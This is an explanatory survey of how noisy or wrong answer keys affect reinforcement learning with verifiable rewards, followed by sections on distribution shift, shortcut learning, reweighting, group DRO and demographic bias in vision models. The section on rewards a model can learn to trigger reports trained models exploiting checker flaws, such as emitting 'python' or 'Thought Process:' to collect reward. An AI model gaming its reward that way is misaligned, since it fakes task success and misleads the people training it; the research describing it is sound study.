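In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), an automatic check sets the reward, often by comparing the model's answers with an answer key. Most of the studies below use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of answers to each question, and the push on each answer is

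push = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

If 4 of 16 answers match the key and get a reward of 1, each of those gets a push of +1.73 and each of the other 12 gets −0.58. If all 16 get the same reward, every push is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

A checker can fail in two ways. It accepts a wrong answer with probability ρ₀, the false-positive rate, and rejects a correct one with probability ρ₁, the false-negative rate. If these errors are random, a correct answer earns 1−ρ₁ on average and a wrong one earns ρ₀. The difference is

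J = 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁

When both rates equal η, this is the factor 1−2η from the label-flip identity.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how GRPO behaves under such noise. If p is the probability that the model answers a question wrongly and σ is the standard deviation of the reward, p changes at a rate proportional to

−(J/σ) · p²(1−p)²

If J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and noise only slows this down. If J is zero, the model does not learn systematically, and if J is negative, wrong answers replace correct ones. When the researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs with artificially flipped rewards, its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J, as predicted. Under the formula, a model also makes no progress when p is 1, because it never finds a correct answer to reinforce.

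By this measure, ordinary checkers are easily good enough. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a rule-based checker for the MATH-500 benchmark of competition problems that rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, so its J is about 0.90. A language model judging the same problems accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so its J is about 0.50.

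Random noise isn't always as harmless as the theory suggests. According to Gupta and Joshi, a 7-billion-parameter model in Alibaba's Qwen family scored 72.0% on MATH-500 when researchers inverted the rewards on 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without noise. But Meta's Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is still 0.4. Another group found that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model. The theory describes unlimited training with no penalty for drifting from the original model, while real runs usually have a fixed budget and often include such a penalty.

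### The dispute over wrong answer keys

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) reported in *Spurious Rewards* that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answer keys that were all supposed to be wrong raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 24.1 points. Correct keys raised it by 29.1 points, only 5 more, according to the paper's later conference version. Random rewards raised it by 21.4 points, and rewards for the right format alone raised it by 13.8.

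Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, re-examined the same set of wrong keys, which were answers Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to a large collection of mathematics problems and that had been marked as wrong. In a random sample of 20, eight were correct. Some problems had several valid answers, but the original key listed only one. In other cases, the checking program failed to recognise the same answer in another form.

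They then used GPT-5 Pro to list all the valid answers to each problem. A program and a second model compared the "wrong" keys with that list. Finally, they checked 100 samples by hand and found no errors by the second model. In total they removed 16.4% of the data, leaving 12,769 problems.

Training on the remaining keys gave clearly worse results than training on correct ones. Accuracy was 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 on problems from AIME, an American competition, and 8.5 on those from AMC, an easier competition. The model did no better than one rewarded only for formatting its answer correctly. Zhu and Kang found no harmless error rate. The average drop in accuracy rose steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong keys to 9.8 with 100%.

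A single score per problem also does not capture all the damage. When the model could make several attempts at each problem, the one trained on wrong answer keys solved up to 6.1% fewer problems than the untrained model. Its answers were also shorter, averaging 932 tokens on AIME problems, compared with 1,343 for the model trained on correct keys.

The researchers also tested errors that people had made. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a data set of questions paired with database queries, and found that 372 needed correction. They trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a separately corrected test set when trained on the original version. This is probably the most useful result for anyone building such a data set, because the errors were real and the models were large. But 62% is a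 very high error rate, so the result is a poor guide to data sets with only a few mistakes.

Zhu and Kang attribute the original finding mainly to correct answers hidden among the wrong ones, but their own measurements suggest a smaller role. If the loss rises by about 9 points as the share of wrong keys goes from 0 to 100%, making 16% of the keys correct should recover only about 1.5 points of the roughly 4-point MATH-500 gap between the two studies. Some of the rest may come from when training stops, since the model trained on wrong keys peaked at around step 200 and then got worse, while the one trained on correct keys improved until about step 600.

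The two groups also measure against different baselines. A model can improve a lot over its starting point and still end up well below what it would have reached with correct answer keys. Information in the reward can't explain the large gains from random rewards, but there are several other possible explanations.

GRPO uses clipping to limit how far one update may change the probability of an answer. According to *Spurious Rewards*, clipping can amplify a model's existing tendencies even when rewards are random. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the model's answers are.

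Another possibility is that the model had already seen the test problems. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) therefore trained the same Qwen model on artificial arithmetic problems that it could not have seen. Correct rewards led to steady improvement on these problems, while random and incorrect rewards led to small, unstable gains or none.

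*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) adds that the prompt matters. In one experiment, the researchers trained the model OLMo-2 with coin-toss rewards on strings of random tokens. Adding an instruction to solve a maths problem sharply changed the final accuracy. The researchers suggest that the prompt draws out useful behaviour the model already has, and some of the random updates happen to reinforce it.

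Wrong keys are still no substitute for correct ones, though some models tolerate many of them. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced the correct keys for some questions with the model's own most frequent wrong answer to each. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70% of the keys wrong. Llama models in the same subjects, and Qwen models on graph problems, did worse once 50% or more were wrong. Llama's training reward on mathematics was nearly the same at every level of corruption, which suggests that it memorised wrong keys about as easily as right ones, much as the image classifiers did with random labels.

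### Why a wrong key is worse than a random flip

Gupta and Joshi argue that much of the conflict in this literature comes from treating two kinds of error as one. Random flips change from one answer to the next, whereas a wrong key rewards the same wrong answer every time. (This doesn't settle the dispute over *Spurious Rewards*, since both sides there used wrong keys produced by the model.)

Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, gives one popular wrong answer 30% of the time, and gives other wrong answers the rest of the time. If 20% of rewards are flipped at random, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and any wrong answer earns 0.2, so training favors the correct answer in the long run. If the answer key instead lists the popular wrong answer as correct, that answer always earns 1 and the correct one always earns 0, so repeating the question reinforces the error.

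Zhu and Kang found that average reward during training was 149% higher with wrong answer keys than with correct ones, because the model already tended to give the wrong answers in those keys. They call this a confirmation bias loop.

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes active wrong answer keys, which the model sometimes produces, from inactive ones, which it never does. An inactive key gives every answer a reward of zero, so the model learns nothing from that question under GRPO. But supervised training always pushes the model toward a wrong label, even when the model gives that label a very low probability.

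Inactive keys still make training less effective because they waste questions. Yang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 800 problems. Its average score on six mathematics benchmarks was 24.8 before training, 44.5 after training with 10% inactive keys, and 36.1 after training with 50%.

Rare accidental matches may be worse than none. Zhu and Kang also tried random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000 as keys, and the model ended up 6.7 to 27.8 points below its untrained version. They don't isolate the cause, but it may be that GRPO gives the strongest pushes to answers that match by luck. Under its formula, if only one answer out of 16 matches the key, its push is +3.87, more than twice as strong as when four match.

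The damage is limited because the same model learns from all the questions, so learning to solve equations on correctly keyed questions also helps with the wrongly keyed ones. Yang and colleagues found that when half the keys were wrong, the model's accuracy, judged by the true answers, at first rose equally fast on both groups. Later, accuracy on the wrongly keyed questions fell behind. This resembles the early learning and later memorisation in image classifiers.

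One method uses the early phase of training to repair answer keys. If the model's most common answer to a question stays the same over time and makes up a growing share of its answers, the method replaces the key with that answer. When 50% of the keys were inactive, this raised the average score from 36.1 to 44.9.

Relying entirely on the model's own majority answers is much riskier. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained that way improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly. The majority answers became less and less accurate before the collapse, and leaving out the wrong ones kept training stable.

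### Correcting rewards when the error rates are known

If a checker's errors are random and its error rates are known, simple algebra can remove their effect on average. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, replace the observed reward R with

(R − ρ₀) / (1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁)

If a checker has a false-positive rate ρ₀ of 0.1 and a false-negative rate ρ₁ of 0.2, the denominator 1 − ρ₀ − ρ₁ is 0.7. An accepted answer then gets a corrected reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.286, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.143. The checker accepts a correct answer 80% of the time, so the average corrected reward for a correct answer is 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. It accepts a wrong answer 10% of the time, so the average for a wrong answer is 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0. These averages equal the rewards a perfect checker would give.

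The correction makes individual rewards noisier. The two possible values are now 1.43 apart instead of 1, so the variance grows by a factor of 1/J², which is roughly 2 here. The same factor appears in the table of flip rates, and it becomes very large as J approaches zero.

A second version avoids the division and needs only the false-negative rate, ρ₁. It multiplies the update for each answer by ρ₁ if the checker accepts the answer and by ρ₁−1 if the checker rejects it. Here those weights are 0.2 and −0.8. Correct answers get an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong ones get 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. Lowering the probability of wrong answers leaves more for correct ones, so the average update points in the right direction.

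Both versions need a change to GRPO. GRPO subtracts the group average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, which undoes any fixed shift or rescaling of the rewards. In the earlier group, where 4 of 16 answers match the key, the corrected rewards produce the same pushes as before, +1.73 and −0.58. Cai and colleagues therefore skip this normalisation and use the corrected values directly.

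They tested the method by artificially flipping rewards at the same error rates, 0.1 and 0.2. On Qwen and Llama models, both corrections gave results close to training with perfect rewards. The corrections also preserved abilities unrelated to mathematics. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, a small Llama model's score fell from 73.9% to 43.9% after training on uncorrected noisy rewards but stayed at about 74% with either correction.

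It's less clear why the corrections help so much. For random errors, the average update from uncorrected rewards already points in the right direction and is only J times as large as it would be with correct rewards. Restoring its size does little more than a higher learning rate would. The gains may come partly from dropping the group normalisation, or from a better balance between the reward and the penalty for drifting from the original model. Training on uncorrected rewards with the same unnormalised updates would be a useful comparison.

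Zhu and Kang tested the second version on their verified wrong keys and gave it the true error rate. With half the keys wrong, neither it nor any of four other modified algorithms consistently beat ordinary GRPO, and all of them scored 3.1 to 7.3 points lower than training on correct keys did. On the uncorrected database queries, models trained with the correction scored 5.1 to 16.3 points lower than those trained on the repaired set.

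Both corrections give accepted answers a higher value than rejected ones, so they cannot make a correct answer score higher than a wrong answer in the key. Doing that would take information about which keys are wrong. Suppose half the keys are wrong and, averaged over all questions, the checker rejects 50% of correct answers and accepts 20% of wrong ones. The first correction then turns a reward of 1 into 2.67 and a reward of 0 into −0.67. On a question with a wrong key, the answer in the key gets 2.67 and the correct answer gets −0.67. The rewards are right on average over all questions, but the model still learns the wrong answer to this one.

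Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a bias remains when a checker's errors depend on more than whether the answer is correct. They tested one such case, in which the false-negative rate was 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others. Their corrections gave average scores of 31.2% and 31.9%, compared with 17.6% for uncorrected training. But in both kinds of format, correct answers were still more likely to be rewarded than wrong ones, so J was positive throughout, whereas it is effectively negative on a question with an active wrong key.

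### Rewards that a model can learn to trigger

Checkers can also have a flaw that affects every question, such as accepting any answer that contains a trigger phrase. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments by Kazuki Egashira and colleagues, who built such flaws into the checker for simple arithmetic tasks. When the word "python" was enough to earn a reward, accuracy after training was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a correct checker. When opening with "Certainly" was enough, accuracy stalled at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time had no such effect, because using it earned too little reward compared with solving the problem.

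The same thing happens with weaknesses nobody planted. In another study in the review, a language model acting as judge tended to accept answers that began like reasoning. By the end of training, 94% of outputs from the model it was judging consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

The error rate before training does little to predict this. If 1% of a model's wrong answers contain the trigger, the false-positive rate starts at 1% and J at 0.99. But rewarding those answers makes the trigger more common, which raises the false-positive rate. A checker that starts with more mistakes may be much safer if the model cannot learn to cause them. One study trained a model on programming problems whose tests accepted some faulty programs. The training reward rose by an extra 8 points, but accuracy on separate tests barely changed, and the share of false positives did not grow over 800 training steps.

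## What goes wrong when the training sample does not represent the world?

Perfectly labeled examples can still mislead a model if they differ from the cases it will be used on. A hospital may train a model on its own patients and then share it with a hospital that treats very different ones, or a bank may judge today's applicants with a model trained on how borrowers behaved ten years ago.

There are two ways to split up the joint distribution of inputs x and labels y:

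p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x) = p(y) · p(x|y)

p(y|x) is the probability of a label given the input, and p(x|y) is the probability of an input given the label. The standard kinds of distribution shift differ in which of these probabilities changes.

In covariate shift, the mix of inputs changes, but the probability of each label for a given input stays the same. Suppose a clinic trains a skin-cancer model mostly on patients under 50 and then uses it in a nursing home. A mole of a given appearance on a patient of a given age is as likely to be cancer as before, but kinds of mole that were rare in training are now common. A model that had learned the right probability for every input would still be right in the nursing home. The shift does harm when the model had little training data on the inputs it now sees, or when it is too simple to be right everywhere and training has fitted it to the inputs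 that were most common in the training data.

In label shift, the frequency of each class, p(y), changes between training and use, but the distribution of features within each class, p(x|y), stays the same. Suppose a test detects 90% of ill patients and clears 90% of healthy ones. In a specialist ward where half the patients are ill, 90% of positive results are correct. In a screening programme where 1% of people are ill, only about 8% of positive results are correct, even though the illness looks the same in both places.

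In concept shift, p(y|x) changes. Borrowers with the same income and debts might default 4% of the time in a boom and 10% of the time in a recession. A model trained in the boom would then underestimate default risk in the recession, even for borrowers exactly like those in its training data.

Real cases often mix covariate shift with a change in p(y|x). A bank learns who repays only from the applicants it approved. If approval depended only on facts in the file, the difference between approved and rejected applicants is covariate shift. But if loan officers also turned down people who seemed evasive in the interview, approved applicants are safer than rejected ones with identical files, so p(y|x) differs too. The bank can't tell which happened from its repayment records, because it has none for rejected applicants.

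### How an average hides a group

Suppose 95% of a model's training data comes from group A and 5% from group B, and the model is wrong on 2% of A and 20% of B. A test set with the same mix gives an error of

0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 20% = 2.9%

The same model has an error of 11% in a population split evenly between the groups and 20% in a clinic that serves only group B.

The designer could check the errors on group B separately, but a test set of 1,000 cases contains only about 50 from B. With so few cases, a measured error rate of 20% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way.

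Empirical risk minimisation reduces the average error over the training sample, so a small group's errors count for little. If group A makes up 95% of the sample and group B 5%, lowering A's error by one percentage point improves the average as much as lowering B's by 19. If the groups need different rules but the model can learn only a single simple one, training will favour A. A flexible model can treat the groups differently, but it has to learn about B from a twentieth of the data.

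### Why more data does not help

Collecting ten times as many examples with the same 95–5 mix would make the 2.9% more precise and leave it just as far from 11%. The statistician Xiao-Li Meng, in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), worked out how much an uneven sample is worth. For any quantity recorded on part of a population,

sample average − population average = ρ × √((1−f)/f) × σ

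Here f is the fraction of the population sampled, σ is the standard deviation of the quantity across the whole population, and ρ is the correlation between being in the sample and the value of the quantity. The formula is an exact algebraic identity, so it holds however the sample was selected, as long as the recorded values are true.

A genuine random sample of n people has an average squared error of about σ²/n. Setting the two squared errors equal gives the size of the random sample that would do equally well:

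effective sample size ≈ f/(1−f) × 1/ρ²

Meng applied this to a large survey about the 2016 US presidential election and estimated ρ at about −0.005 for reporting a vote for Donald Trump. With answers from 1% of eligible voters, about 2.3 million people, the effective sample size is 0.0101 × 40,000, or about 400.

A correlation (ρ) of only −0.005 between supporting Trump and answering a poll can produce an error far larger than the poll's reported margin. Suppose half the population supports Trump, and 0.95% of his supporters answer compared with 1.05% of everyone else. Then ρ is −0.005, and the sample puts his support at 47.5% instead of 50%. With 2.3 million answers, the usual formula gives a margin of error of 0.06 points, but the estimate is off by 2.5 points, or about 76 standard errors.

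If ten times as many people answer but Trump's supporters remain about 10% less likely to do so than others, his share of the sample is still 47.5%. In the formula, f rises from 1% to 10%, but the magnitude of ρ also grows, to about 0.017, so the effective sample size stays at 400.

Covering most of the population doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Meng quotes a US Census Bureau official who asked whether an 80% non-random sample is better than a 5% random one. According to the formula, the 80% sample is better for the American electorate only if ρ, the correlation between being in the sample and the value being measured, is smaller than about 0.0006.

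Nobody can estimate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in the sample has responded. Meng could calculate it only because the election later revealed the true result. In 2021, Valerie Bradley, Meng and colleagues used vaccination records to make a similar check on surveys of COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. One survey with about 250,000 responses a week overestimated uptake by 17 percentage points, while a carefully designed panel of about 1,000 people came close to the official figure.

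The identity is about averages, and Meng treats predictions for individuals as a separate and harder problem. The identity still applies exactly to a rule's empirical risk, because that risk is an average. Here ρ is the correlation between being sampled and being misclassified. If a rule fails mostly on people who rarely enter the sample, ρ is negative and the rule's error rate is lower in the sample than in the population. Since ρ differs from rule to rule, an uneven sample can also change which rule appears best.

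### What theory can promise in a new setting

Suppose a company has a spam filter trained at one office and wants to know how it will do at another, where nobody has labelled any mail. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved an upper limit on the error of any rule h in the new setting:

R_new(h) ≤ R_old(h) + ½d + λ

R_old(h) is the rule's error at the old office, which the company can measure with the labels it has.

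The divergence d measures how much the old office's mail differs from the new office's, using disagreements between rules in the class. Any two rules disagree on some share of messages, which can be counted without labels. That share can differ between the two offices, and ½d is the largest such difference over all pairs of rules. For example, the rules "lottery" and "lottery or refund" disagree on messages that mention refunds but not lotteries. If these make up 2% of the old office's mail and 9% of the new office's, ½d is at least 7 percentage points.

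The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of errors in the old and new settings that any single rule in the class can achieve. It is small only if one rule works well in both.

The proof compares h with the best joint rule, h*, whose errors at the two offices add up to λ. Whenever h is wrong at the new office, either h* is also wrong or the two rules disagree. So the error of h there is at most the error of h* plus the rate at which the two rules disagree. That disagreement rate is at most ½d higher than at the old office. At the old office, the rules can disagree only when one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

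The company can estimate the divergence by labeling every old message 0 and every new one 1, then training a classifier to tell them apart. If no classifier in the relevant class beats chance, d is zero. If one separates the messages perfectly, ½d is 1 and the bound is useless. The estimate also needs a margin for sampling error, which is too large to be practical. For the filter with 20 words, the formula adds about 28 points with 100,000 messages from each office, and about 3 points with ten million from each.

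A larger sample can't help with λ, which depends on labels from the new office. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) calls it the "nonestimable term", and *A New PAC-Bayesian Perspective on Domain Adaptation* (2015) notes that researchers assume it is low. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) replaces λ with a measure of how much the correct labelling rules differ between the two settings. This can give a tighter bound, but measuring that difference also requires labels from the new setting.

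A cleverer algorithm can't remove the need for such an assumption. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example that can be restated with blood tests. Suppose one hospital's patients are all healthy and their readings are the odd numbers from 1 to 1,999, while another hospital's patients are all ill and their readings are the even numbers from 0 to 1,998. The algorithm can only choose a threshold below which it classifies patients as ill.

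Covariate shift holds here because no reading occurs at both hospitals, so none has conflicting labels. These rules can barely distinguish the two sets of readings, so ½d is only 0.001. For each hospital, some rule classifies every patient correctly. But a model trained at the first hospital classifies everyone as healthy and is wrong about every patient at the second. Only λ, which is 0.999, reflects this failure.

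Real data won't be this extreme, but the example illustrates a problem with covariate shift, the assumption that identical inputs have identical labels in both settings. When inputs are as varied as medical scans or e-mails, almost none occurs in both settings, so this assumption is nearly impossible to check. Ben-David and colleagues proved that covariate shift does not guarantee success when combined with only a small divergence or only a rule that works in both settings.

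A modest number of labels from the new setting is therefore very useful. With 500 randomly chosen labelled cases, the company could measure an error rate of 20% to within about 3.5 points and wouldn't need the bound.

### Shortcuts

The correct rule is sometimes harder to learn than a shortcut, which is a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with why it is right. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists several known cases. One image classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the photographs, and another recognised wolves by the snow behind them. A pneumonia model relied on markers in chest X-rays that showed which hospital had taken them, because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than others. Models for detecting cancer in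 tissue slides have picked up a laboratory's staining method.

None of these examples has a wrong label, and a test set from the same source will contain the same shortcut. The standard way to check a model is to test it on data held back from training, where using the tag, the snow or the stain improves its score.

In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) studied the problem in a controlled setting by building a data set called Waterbirds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new backgrounds so that 95% of each type appeared in its usual surroundings.

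| Training images | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A standard image network trained on these 4,795 pictures classified all of them correctly. On new pictures with the same mix, it was right 97.3% of the time, but its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the group it handled worst of the four, was 60.0%. This barely lowers the average because waterbirds on land make up only 1.2% of the data, so a 40% error rate on them adds half a point to the overall error.

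The network classified all 56 exceptions correctly in training. It seems to have used the background for most images and memorised the exceptions one by one, much as the networks in the previous section memorised random labels. Memorising those 56 images does little to help it classify new images of waterbirds on land.

Sagawa and colleagues found the same pattern in two other tasks. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, a model that classified hair as blond or dark was right 94.8% of the time on average but only 41.1% on its worst group. Blond men, the rarest group, made up less than 1% of the training images. In MultiNLI, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Contradictions in the training data often contain words such as "never". Accuracy was 82.5% on average and 65.7% on the worst group.

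The problem persists in models trained on far larger datasets. CLIP, a family of OpenAI models trained to match pictures from the web with their captions, can sort the birds in Waterbirds without any training on that dataset. In *SAGE* (2025), three ways of doing this with one of the smaller CLIP models averaged 87.3% to 92.7% accuracy, but their worst-group accuracy was only 41.3% to 48.4%. The model presumably learned the link between birds and backgrounds from the web images.

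A drop in accuracy on unusual backgrounds doesn't prove that a model relies on a shortcut, though. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) re-examined a benchmark meant to show how much CLIP depends on backgrounds by sorting animal photographs into easy and hard sets. It found that most of the failures were confusions between similar animals. Waterbirds avoids some of this ambiguity because researchers chose its backgrounds.

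### Reweighting the examples

If some kinds of example are too rare in the training data, an obvious remedy is to count them more heavily. Importance weighting multiplies the loss on each training example by

w(x) = p_new(x) / p_old(x)

which is how much more common the input is in the new setting than in the old one. An input that is ten times as common in the new setting counts ten times. On average, the weighted loss on old data then equals the ordinary loss on new data, because p_old(x) · w(x) = p_new(x). For label shift, the weights are p_new(y)/p_old(y).

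In the two-group case, reweighting a 95–5 mix to an even one requires a weight of 0.5/0.95 = 0.53 for group A and 0.5/0.05 = 10 for group B. The weighted error is then 11%, the correct figure for an even mix. The result also has more random variation, since half of it now depends on a twentieth of the examples. By a standard formula, 1,000 examples with these weights give about as much precision as 190 equally weighted ones. If group B were missing altogether, its weight would be infinite and there would be no examples to apply it to.

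Reweighting the inputs also assumes that p(y|x) is the same in both settings. Ben-David and colleagues proved that some pairs of tasks have indistinguishable training data, yet reweighting greatly improves the result for one task and badly damages it for the other.

Weighting some training examples more heavily than others can also lose its effect on a neural network as training continues. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2018) trained networks to tell cats from dogs in 10,000 small images and varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the class weights strongly affected how many new images the networks called dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data the effect had gone. Networks with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images, about as often as networks with the same class weights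 and different random starting points (78%).

Importance weights determine which training mistakes a model avoids when it can't avoid them all, but a network that fits every training example has no such trade-off to make. It keeps training because the loss −ln p never quite reaches zero, but the gradient from a correctly classified example shrinks exponentially as its score rises. A weight of 256 is cancelled once the example's score is higher by ln 256, or about 5.5. As all the scores grow, this fixed difference matters less and less, and the boundary between cats and dogs ends up where it would have been without weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gave a formal theory of the effect, and *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) found it again on the same kind of images.

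Byrd and Lipton restored some of the importance weights' effect with an L2 penalty, which adds the sum of the squared network weights to the loss and so keeps the scores from growing without limit. But the importance weights' influence then depends on the size of the penalty, and it's unclear how to choose that size. Dropout, another common way to prevent overfitting, made no difference.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) attributes the failure of importance weighting to the loss function instead. If the loss shrinks like 1/score, an example's pull on the model shrinks like 1/score². An example with a weight of 256 then pulls only as hard as an example with a weight of 1 when its score is 16 times as high. That ratio stays the same as the scores grow, so the weights still affect the final boundary. The paper proves this for linear models and supports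 it with experiments on neural networks.

### Training for the worst group

Fixed weights also require a guess about the mix of cases in the new setting. Group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO) avoids the guess by preparing for the least favourable mix. The designer divides the training data into groups, such as the four in Waterbirds, and training looks for the parameters θ that minimise

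max over groups g of L_g(θ)

where L_g is the average loss on group g. Any mix of the groups has a loss somewhere between those of the best and the worst group, so a low value for the worst one covers them all. In practice, the program keeps a weight for each group, raises the weights of groups with high loss as training goes on, and updates the network with the weighted examples.

Group DRO on its own helps less than one would expect, for the same reason that the effect of importance weights fades. When Sagawa and colleagues trained networks with group DRO and ordinary settings, the networks fitted nearly every training example, which left almost no training loss to rebalance. Worst-group accuracy rose from 60.0% to 76.9% on Waterbirds but stayed at 41.1% on CelebA.

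They then made memorisation harder by raising the L2 penalty for Waterbirds to 10,000 times its usual value. Group DRO reached 84.6% on the worst group, while ordinary training with the same penalty fell to 21.3%, because a network that can't memorise the exceptions does best on average by following the background and getting the exceptions wrong. Stopping training early had a similar effect, with 86.0% for group DRO and 6.7% for ordinary training. Early stopping protected the image classifiers in the previous section from random label errors, but it hurt ordinary training here because the exceptions have correct labels and the network stopped before learning them.

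Small groups do worse on new data than in training, so a further refinement adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n examples, where C is a constant to tune. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds rose from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with ordinary training and with a form of importance weighting that samples every group equally often. They tuned the penalty and training length separately for each method.

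| Average / worst-group accuracy | Ordinary training | Equal sampling of groups | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0% / 63.7% | 95.1% / 88.0% | 93.5% / 91.4% |
| CelebA | 94.9% / 47.8% | 92.9% / 83.3% | 92.9% / 88.9% |
| MultiNLI | 82.8% / 66.4% | 81.2% / 64.8% | 81.4% / 77.7% |

On the two image tasks, equal sampling brings most of the benefit once memorisation is limited. On MultiNLI, it does slightly worse than ordinary training even on the worst group, apparently because it overemphasises the rarest group at the expense of the others. On Waterbirds, group DRO raises the error on the original mix from 3.0% to 6.5%. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how likely the mix is to change and how serious a mistake on a rare case would be.

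The main objection to group DRO is that it needs a group label for every training and validation example, so someone must already have noticed the shortcut and marked where it occurs. Nobody would have thought to label horse pictures by copyright tag before finding out that the tag mattered. However, Sagawa and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy can stay high even when the groups are somewhat wrong, which weakens the objection a little.

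Tuning is another weak point. Delzer and Bender tested such methods under conditions closer to medical practice, with 1,000 images and a shortcut that held for 98% of them. In the symmetric version, each rare group had eight training images and two validation images. With two validation images, a group's measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, which is too coarse to guide the choice of a penalty. They conclude that the shortage of rare cases makes tuning unreliable. An automatic tool for finding the groups also performed poorly with complex features and severe imbalance.

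Counterfactual knowledge distillation was the most consistent method in their comparison. A program edits an image until the model changes its answer, and a person or a second model judges whether the true class has also changed. If it hasn't, the edited image is added to the training data with its original label, which supplies the missing combinations of class and background. The method doesn't require group labels and can work even when a group has no examples, where group DRO has nothing to train on for that group. However, Bender helped develop the method, so an independent comparison would be useful. The study also applied group DRO to an already biased model instead of using it from the start, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

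*Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (2026) also deals with groups that have no training examples, by making the image representations of CLIP-like models insensitive to backgrounds. The method's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was almost the same whether 95% or 100% of the training birds appeared against their usual backgrounds.

Group DRO could also go wrong if one group has more label errors than the others. Suppose 20% of a group's labels are randomly flipped. A network that can't memorise them will have a high loss on that group whatever it learns, so training will keep giving that group most of the weight and neglect groups whose loss could still be reduced.

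### People and languages with too little data

*Gender Shades* (Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, 2018) tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. It used 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. The study also found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% of one widely used set of face photographs and 86% of another. The companies had not published their training data, so the study could not show that under-representation caused the errors.

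The companies quickly improved their systems. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5% at Microsoft, from 34.5% to 4.1% at Megvii and from 34.7% to 17.0% at IBM. Amazon, which the original study had not covered, had an error rate of 31.4%. So the gap could be reduced, and publishing error rates by group probably did much to reduce it.

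Later in 2019 the US standards institute NIST published tests of 189 face-recognition algorithms, which decide whether two photographs show the same person. Many of them wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times as often as white faces. Some algorithms developed in Asia showed no such gap between Asian and white faces, which suggests that training data contribute to the gap.

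Agostina Larrazabal and colleagues (2020) trained chest X-ray classifiers on data sets with different proportions of men and women, keeping everything else the same. The classifiers did worse on whichever sex was scarce in training. That control makes the study a better test of under-representation than an audit of a finished product.

The problem persists in newer medical models. Yuzhe Yang and colleagues, in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), compared board-certified radiologists with models that read chest X-rays. The models underdiagnosed marginalised groups, and did so even more often in subgroups such as Black women. A shortage of examples is one possible cause. Another is that hospitals recorded some patients' diseases less reliably, in which case adding more records of the same kind would not help.

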